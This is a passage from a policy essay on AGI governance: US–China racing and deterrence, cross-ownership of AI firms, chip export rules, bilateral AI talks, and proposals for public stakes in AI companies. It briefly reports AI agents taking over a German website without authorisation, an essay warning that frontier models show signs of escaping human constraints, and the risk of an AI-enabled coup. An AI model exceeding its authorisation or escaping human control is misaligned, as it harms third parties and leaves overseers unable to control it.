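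The two philosophers warn readers not to rely on the exact values, and they suggest in a footnote that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If a race between the two countries were worth −1 and losing were still worth 0, restraint would be better even if it had no influence on China. Much of the disagreement about racing therefore concerns whether a dangerous race is worse than a Chinese victory.

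In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. They cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no public evidence that China was pursuing such a race. Chinese companies still publish their best models' weights, which would be surprising in an all-out race. However, by November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing a technological lead as America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Chinese officials believe that America is racing, they have more reason to race themselves.

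Instead of racing, the United States and China could each threaten to sabotage any attempt by the other to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might work for a while but not permanently, because better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without huge data centres. If data centres became too well defended for hackers, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which could lead to nuclear war. A merged Western project would probably be easier to identify as a target than several companies with data centres in many countries, which would make the threat more credible but also make an attack more tempting.

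### Owning part of a rival's company

Bostrom accepts that shares in American companies are "certainly not enough" at present to make rivals abandon their own AGI projects. He claims only that shares might make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent. A rival that owned many shares and trusted the US government to respect its property might still build its own AGI if it expected the United States to withhold its most capable systems. Dividends would not protect it from an opponent whose AI could plan military operations or break into its computers.

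Bostrom suggests capping any one country's stake at 20%, which would be worth about $220 billion at the price of Anthropic's public offering. China's official military budget was about $250 billion in 2025. A government that spends that much on its armed forces every year is unlikely to accept lasting military inferiority in return for an asset worth less than one year's budget. It might accept if it expected the shares to become fifty times more valuable, but then it would also expect American AI to become much more powerful.

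Shares should discourage sabotage more than they discourage racing. A government that owned 20% of a company would lose $20 billion if it did $100 billion of damage to the company. It could avoid most of that loss by quietly selling its shares first, or even make money by betting that the price would fall. Requiring large foreign shareholders to hold their shares for several years would help, but it would also make the shares less attractive.

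The United States could also freeze a rival's shares in a crisis. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The threat of a freeze might deter an attack by a country that already owned a large stake, but it would also make China reluctant to buy one.

Bostrom's argument also relies on the personal investments of influential people in rival countries. In May 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese Communist Party had forbidden the spouses and children of its most senior officials to own shares or property abroad. If the party enforces the ban, the people with the most influence over China's AI policy are among those least able to invest in American AI.

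The argument is more persuasive in a situation Bostrom describes, in which everyone has become convinced that a race would be extremely likely to end in a catastrophe with misaligned AI. A rival would then already have a strong reason to stop, and it would lose less by stopping if it owned part of the remaining project.

Investors in each country can buy shares in some of the other's AI companies, within limits. A Chinese state fund could buy Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq, and a small holding without special rights would not normally fall under the American review of foreign investment. China's currency controls allow ordinary investors on the mainland to convert only $50,000 a year, and they may not spend it on foreign shares. They have to use approved funds instead, which had a combined quota of about $170 billion in mid-2025. If those funds sold everything else they owned, they could buy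 about 15% of Anthropic.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its AI to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. A Chinese investor can therefore earn money from models that Chinese companies may not use, a problem Bostrom concedes.

American rules that took effect in January 2025 forbid Americans to finance private Chinese companies that train very large AI models, but exempt publicly traded shares. Americans can buy shares of Alibaba in New York, or of the developers Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so Alibaba's foreign shareholders own a Cayman Islands company that controls parts of the business only through contracts. These shareholders would have little protection if Beijing decided not to honour the contracts. The two-way investment that Bostrom has in mind is therefore partly legal, but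 it is least reliable as a way to reassure a government about its security.

### Restrictions on chips

The United States already limited which AI chips China could import, but Chinese companies could rent better ones in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200. He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to develop its own chips, and he thought the country was probably many years behind.

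The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to overseas chips entirely. That would add about six months between releases. At the latest pace measured by METR, the length of tasks that leading models can complete would roughly triple in that time. But Moonshot's estimate is for the worst case, and the company may still obtain some computing power through licences or Chinese chips.

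If the rule works, it will lengthen the American lead and leave several American companies competing, which weakens the case for merging them. It could also encourage China to start a national project, an effect that Hadshar and Davidson feared a merger would have. If China has too few chips for all its developers, its government has a reason to give them to one or two.

Chip restrictions also make copying more valuable, because they can slow a developer's training but do not stop it from learning from a competitor's answers. Before the September talks, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint described American worries that Chinese developers were distilling American models, or training their own on the outputs. Washington also feared that China would build a model as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos.

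### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. When Asia Society wrote about the next round of talks, the nuclear statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

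Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, as *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports. Officials had held the first round by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two sides announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

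Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, but the Chinese text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This difference is harmless in itself, but it is a reason for caution when only one side has described an agreement.

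The incident channel could still be useful. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German website without authorisation. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would have to persuade Beijing quickly that it had not ordered the attack. This would be easier if the agents belonged to one of several private companies than if they belonged to the country's only AGI developer and it worked closely with the government.

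At another meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

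These meetings show that both governments are willing to send officials to discuss AI and want other countries to know it, but not that either has given anything up. The September announcements set no limit on training or weapons and gave neither side a right to inspect the other. The chip rule, which took effect on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen, is stronger evidence of American priorities because it has legal force and costs American companies sales.

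China's official summary of the September talks also contained the phrase "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. An essay for party members is better evidence of real concern than a diplomatic phrase, but it does not restrict any Chinese developer.

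A promise of human control also does not specify which humans are in control. An army of AI systems that obeyed one ruler would satisfy it. The promise is therefore relevant to misalignment but does not protect against concentrated power.

The number of developers would affect how well an agreement between the United States and China worked. With one project in each country, inspectors would have fewer places to watch and each president could order a halt directly. But a president could more easily restart a single project in secret, because no domestic competitors would notice and object. With several companies, both governments would need laws that bound all of them. The United States has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments and orders to individual companies.

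American officials also disagree with China about how far such talks should go. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position would not rule out a narrow agreement between two countries, which the expert quoted by aisafetychina recommends. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

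### Countries outside the two powers

Most countries will not build AGI themselves, so they depend on what the United States and China offer them.

| Arrangement | What other countries could get | Main weakness for them |
|---|---|---|
| An American state project | Whatever access Washington allows | No ownership and no alternative American supplier |
| One American company with open shares | Profits, some votes and access to its products | The US government can block exports |
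| Several American companies with open shares | The same, with lower prices and a choice of supplier | One export rule can cover every company |
| An international project | Votes for members, and perhaps free shares for others | The largest member may dominate it |
| Chinese open-weight models | Models they can download and keep | They depend on China for the next generation |

Bostrom lists several ways for other governments to influence an American company besides buying shares. They can regulate its products at home and keep it out of their markets if it breaks local law. He suggests that if it is a public benefit corporation, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting its mission. They can also put diplomatic pressure on the US government and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own territory. A large market such as the European Union could use regulation effectively,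 but a small country that banned a leading AI company might harm itself more than the company.

The November chip rule shows how the rivalry restricts other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier to build a data centre in Malaysia than a Malaysian one would.

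In July 2026 China offered these countries an alternative when it published a plan for international cooperation on AI, which includes better access to computing power and support for open-source development (Shanghai government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). A country that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever either superpower decides, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to the company's two best models overnight in June. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading American models, and a country would still need chips to run them. China could also stop publishing model weights once its models had military value.

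On 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Such a compact could apply to one developer or to many. Its disclosure rules would be particularly valuable if there were only one, since no competitor could expose its failures.

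The compact is still a proposal. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, and Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait until countries have agreed on principles. Without the United States and China, the compact would bind almost none of the frontier developers directly. Its members could still bar a company from selling AI in their countries unless it disclosed serious incidents and accepted independent checks. A company with customers in those countries would have a commercial reason to comply, even if its own government had refused to sign.

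## Proposals for public ownership of AI companies

By July 2026 a left-wing senator, a Republican president and the chief executive of OpenAI had all suggested giving the American public shares in AI companies. They disagreed about how large the stake should be, whether the shares should carry voting rights and whether companies should be able to refuse. Most of the proposals rely on a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares on behalf of citizens.

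### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would tax companies in shares instead of money. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of every class. A company with 10 billion shares would issue another 10 billion, leaving its existing owners with half of the company.

The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That includes Nvidia and the large cloud companies as well as frontier developers. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, so Alphabet would have to split its AI work from its advertising. Read literally, the rule would also stop a company that runs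 shops, such as Amazon, from owning part of Anthropic.

Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. The fund would therefore always own half the company and gain half of any money the company raised. If a company sold $10 billion of new shares, $5 billion of value would pass from the private owners to the fund. This would be a heavy charge on an industry that needs a lot of capital, and it would give companies a reason to borrow instead of selling shares.

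An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint seven commissioners with the Senate's consent. The commission would name as many directors at each company as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit.

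With half of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass anything. In practice, it would usually get its way because many small shareholders never vote. Founders would lose much of their control. If the separated AI company kept Meta's share structure, Mark Zuckerberg's portion of the votes would fall from about 60% to 30%.

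Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on payments to residents and on services such as health care and housing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that this would allow a payment of more than $1,000 a person. But the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. Because private owners would receive the same dividends on their half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Few fast-growing AI companies pay dividends.

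Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely in June to become law under a Republican Congress, and it has not been enacted. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### Trump, Altman and Amodei

On 5 June President Trump told reporters that "pieces" of AI companies "could be given to the American public", making the public the companies' partner, the Miami Herald reports. He did not say what percentage the public would get or who would vote the shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes the stakes as voluntary and calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Trump said he had already spoken to the companies, which surprised some of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

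The US government has recent experience of such deals. In 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) treats AI as a possible addition to the government's fast-growing collection of shareholdings.

OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund in April. It wants every citizen to have a stake in AI-driven growth, "including those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman had meanwhile been pitching a government stake to officials in private, and that in June he told Sanders he could not support 50% but wanted to work with him on the general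 idea. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government 5%, according to Moon (2026).

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei instead favours progressive taxes, either on everyone or on AI companies in particular, and asks rich people to give more away. His company, Anthropic, has gone further by proposing "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI", as quoted in the official summary of Sanders's bill.

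| Proposal | Who gives up shares | How much | Who votes them | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Every large AI, AI chip, data centre and robotics company, by law | 50% | A seven-member commission | US residents |
| Trump's remarks | Leading AI companies, by agreement | Not specified | Not specified | The American public |
| Altman's reported offer | Leading AI companies, by agreement | 5% each | Not specified | A US sovereign fund |
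| Amodei's essay | Nobody, since companies and the rich pay taxes | None | Nobody | Whoever the government spends the taxes on |

As far as outsiders know, no frontier developer had given the government shares by early December 2026. The White House Accord does not cover ownership.

### What 5% and 50% would be worth

Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the price of its public offering. Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for the fund implies that the companies his bill covers are worth $14 trillion in total. The table divides stakes of each size among about 343 million Americans or 8.2 billion people worldwide.

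| Stake | Total value | Per US resident | Per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of Anthropic | $55 billion | $160 | $7 |
| 50% of Anthropic | $550 billion | $1,600 | $67 |
| 5% of all the companies | $700 billion | $2,040 | $85 |
| 50% of all the companies | $7 trillion | $20,400 | $850 |

These figures are the total value of the shares. With a 5% yearly payout, the largest stake would pay each American about $1,020 a year, or each person on Earth $43, and the smallest would pay each American $8. The figures also assume that the transfer would not lower the companies' valuations, but it might if investors expected the new directors to put other goals ahead of profit.

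American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, which doubts that a fund could replace many lost incomes. Even the largest payout, $350 billion, is about 3% of that sum. If AI took over a tenth of all paid work, the lost wages would be more than three times the payout. The companies would probably be worth more in that case, because employers would be paying them for the work. But competition between them might pass most of the savings to customers instead.

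In a separate Fortune article, the finance scholar Patrick Schena asks what would happen if AI companies' share prices fell. Sanders's office answers that the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who relied on the payments would lose income. Payments from Alaska's oil fund, which the bill uses as an example, fell from $3,284 per resident in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

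### What Americans think

Much of the confidence behind these proposals comes from one poll. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the survey company Verasight questioned 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 849 read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer half of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public", and 69% supported this. The other 841 read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported it. Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) reports the first group's 69% as the result for the whole sample.

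Each half-sample has a margin of error of about four points, so the overall effect of Sanders's name could be due to chance. The effect was larger among Republicans, whose support fell from 59% to 48% when they saw his name, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

The wording probably raised support. People could not answer "not sure", and 48 of the 69 points came from people only somewhat in favour. The question said the American public would own the fund but did not mention the federal government, which would appoint its managers. Nor did it mention that existing shareholders, including many people with pensions, would lose half their stake. If people answered the questions in the published order, they had just considered job losses, biological weapons and AI that humans cannot shut down.

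Other polls asked directly about government ownership and got very different answers. Opinion Today (2026) summarises a CNBC poll from July 2026, and *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (Napolitan News Service, 2025) reports an earlier one.

| Poll | What it asked about | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Half of AI companies' stock for a fund owned by the public | 69% | 32% |
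| The same, naming Sanders | The same | 64% | 36% |
| CNBC, July 2026 | Federal ownership of part of US companies | 19% | 49% |
| Napolitan, August 2025 | A significant federal stake in a private company | 23% | 56% |

The questions also differ in subject, since only Verasight's was about AI. Support clearly varies with the details of the proposal. In the Napolitan poll, 43% favoured the government's purchase of Intel shares, but only 23% approved of such purchases in general. The Washington Times (2025) reported 62% support for government stakes in companies that take subsidies and are important to national security.

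CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which people read short arguments for and against each of 79 economic policies and then had to choose a side. Job training and other labour-market policies won significantly more support than ownership schemes. CSAIP wants the public to share in the gains from AI, so it had no obvious motive to understate support for public ownership.

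Americans are more consistent about regulation. In Verasight's survey, 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a risky AI system. Asked who should have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 68% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found that 52% of voters feared big technology companies more and 47% feared big government more, whereas in 2019 far more voters feared big government. Distrust of the companies therefore explains Verasight's 69% better than general enthusiasm for state ownership does. None of these questions was about how many companies should build AGI.

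### A government that owns what it regulates

Supporters of publicly owned shares want people without savings to receive part of the profits and the public to have a vote on decisions that a few founders now make. Sanders also argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI's wealth should benefit humanity because AI grew out of humanity's collective knowledge.

The main objection is that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to restrain. According to Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, public ownership would encourage the government to weaken regulation, suppress competition and promote AI whether or not people used it responsibly. If Nvidia's value doubled, the value of the fund's stake would double too, and the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Abdullahi (2026), in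 *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the same concern about OpenAI's much smaller offer.

The larger the public's stake, the more voters would lose from a safety rule that lowers the companies' value. Suppose a rule that delayed new models cut the value of all the companies by 10%. A fund with half of the shares would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment to each American would fall by about $100, which voters would notice. A fund with 5% would lose $70 billion, and the payment would fall by about $10.

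The government already has a financial interest in AI profits because it taxes them at 21%. A 5% share of after-tax profits would be worth as much as raising that rate to 25%, and a 50% share as much as raising it to 60.5%. A small non-voting stake would therefore change the government's motives only slightly, and Altman's offer is a smaller concession than it sounds. Schneier on Security cites the Norwegian state's stakes in oil companies as a warning. Owning two-thirds of its largest oil company has not stopped Norway from taxing oil profits at 78%, but the stake and the tax both give the state reasons to keep drilling.

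Whether public ownership would protect the leading companies depends on which companies have to take part. If the government held shares only in today's leaders, it would lose money if a newcomer won their customers. Under Sanders's bill, the fund would also own half of the newcomer once the newcomer's AI receipts passed $200 million, so the government would have less reason to favour the leaders. But the newcomer might never reach that threshold, because its early investors would expect to lose half of their stake if it succeeded.

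An owner of half the industry would still gain from less competition. In the textbook market described earlier, under a monopoly the fund's half of the profits would be worth 25% of the possible gain, compared with 14% with five companies. If all the customers were American, they would lose far more from monopoly prices than the fund gained. But many customers would be foreigners, who would pay the higher prices and receive nothing from the fund.

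The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, treats Sanders's bill as a threat to competition because the commission would control the fund's votes. The bill does forbid the commission to use its votes in rival companies in a way that coordinates their conduct. Sanders's office says Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". However, on a plain reading of that rule, the commission could slow a single company but not make several pause together.

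The same votes could give politicians influence over what AI models say and whom they serve. The commissioners would have some independence, because they would serve for five years, publish their votes every quarter and own no AI shares, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But since 2025 President Trump has dismissed members of several commissions with similar protection. The president would also have to choose commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. If one party held the presidency and both houses, it would write every list, limited mainly by the rule that no more than four commissioners may belong to one party.

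This weakens the dual veto in Bostrom's model. If the government asked five companies to help it misuse AI, each board would include directors chosen by the same commission. The companies would still compete in the market but would be less independent of the government.

### Full nationalisation or no state ownership

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, opposes Sanders's bill and warned in June that government stakes could lead to nationalisation, as Jason Ma (2026) reports in Fortune. Sacks acknowledged that the idea appeals even to conservatives.

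Supporters of full nationalisation can argue that under partial public ownership, private investors would still press for speed and the government would share their interest in profit. A state that owned all the companies outright could order its laboratories to stop racing each other, accept years of losses and give the products away. Supporters can also argue that if AGI could decide a war, no private person should own it, just as no private person may own a nuclear weapon.

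Nationalisation need not leave only one developer. In 1952 the American government founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, to compete with Los Alamos, and it still owns both. Rival laboratories can check each other's designs, but if both answer to the president, this does not limit how the president uses them. Nationalisation would put the army, the regulator and the technology under one person, the combination that makes an AI-enabled coup easiest.

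It would also be expensive, because the federal government would owe the owners compensation, and $14 trillion is about twice its annual spending. Sanders's bill avoids this cost by calling the transfer a tax, but shareholders would surely challenge that in court. Foreign investors would also lose half their stakes, without receiving any of the payments. Bostrom wants host governments to renounce this kind of expropriation.

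Opponents of state ownership can reply that taxes would raise money without putting officials on company boards. But a company that makes losses pays little tax on profits, whereas shares would let the public benefit from its rising value years earlier. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would still tax companies that moved their legal home but kept their managers in the United States, though it could not stop researchers from founding new companies in Canada or Singapore.

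A fund that holds shares without voting rights would be a compromise. In *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, Winston Ma (2026) argues that well-designed funds can avoid conflicts between regulating companies and owning them, and that governments should reinvest part of the proceeds instead of paying everything to citizens. The Hoover Institution compares Sanders's plan with Canada's public pension fund, which invests contributions from workers and employers. A fund that buys its shares takes nothing from existing owners, but it needs initial funding and has to pay today's high prices.

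### Sharing the gains beyond one country

Sanders's bill states that the wealth AI generates "must benefit humanity", but it would pay only people in the United States. Trump's and Altman's versions are also limited to the United States. If training on people's work creates a claim to the profits, a Nigerian novelist has the same claim as an American one. Dividing half of the profits equally among everyone on Earth would cut their Gini coefficient from about 0.91 to 0.46, while dividing the same half among Americans alone could leave it almost unchanged.

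Other governments can start their own funds, and Winston Ma gives South Korea and Singapore as examples. Poorer countries without the savings to do this could instead tax AI companies' sales on their territory, but the United States may retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies' digital services after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of any enormous profits it earns, and it would not depend on any country's government. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020. Companies would make the promise before anyone knows which of them will earn such profits, when it costs them little. The payment rises as a company's profits grow relative to world output, now roughly $120 trillion a year. For example, a company might give away 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of anything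 above that. If it made a profit of $3 trillion, it would pay about $371 billion, or $45 for each person on Earth. That is slightly more than Sanders's fund would pay if it shared its money worldwide, but no company earns close to $3 trillion today.

The amount donated depends heavily on the number of companies. Five companies earning $600 billion each would together pay only $24 billion, because none would reach the higher rate. Customers might gain more from the competition than the world would lose in donations, but a clause for a market with several developers would still need to set its rates by their combined profits.

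A company can also renegotiate a pledge as the profits come closer. From 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything beyond that to its nonprofit. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. In exchange, the OpenAI Foundation received its 26% of the shares and a right to more if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This may turn out to be a good bargain for the foundation, but shares that an independent body already owns, such as those in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, are harder to take back.

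International treaties for sharing revenue have raised little money so far. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the minerals of the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind" and gives an international authority the task of sharing the revenue from them. In three decades the authority has had no mining revenue to share, and the United States has never ratified the treaty. The Cali Fund, which began in 2025 under the UN biodiversity convention, covers genetic data, which is more like AI training data than minerals are. Companies that profit from genetic data are asked to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. Because payment is voluntary, the fund received almost nothing in its first months.

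If MacAskill's international project were worth $14 trillion, its free shares would come to about $190 for each person outside the nine founding countries. The United States could do something smaller alone by giving a tenth of the yearly payout from Sanders's fund to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty. That would be $35 billion, or about $44 each. Congress could authorise this in an ordinary spending law. But people abroad have no vote in American elections, and in 2025 the United States closed its main foreign aid agency.
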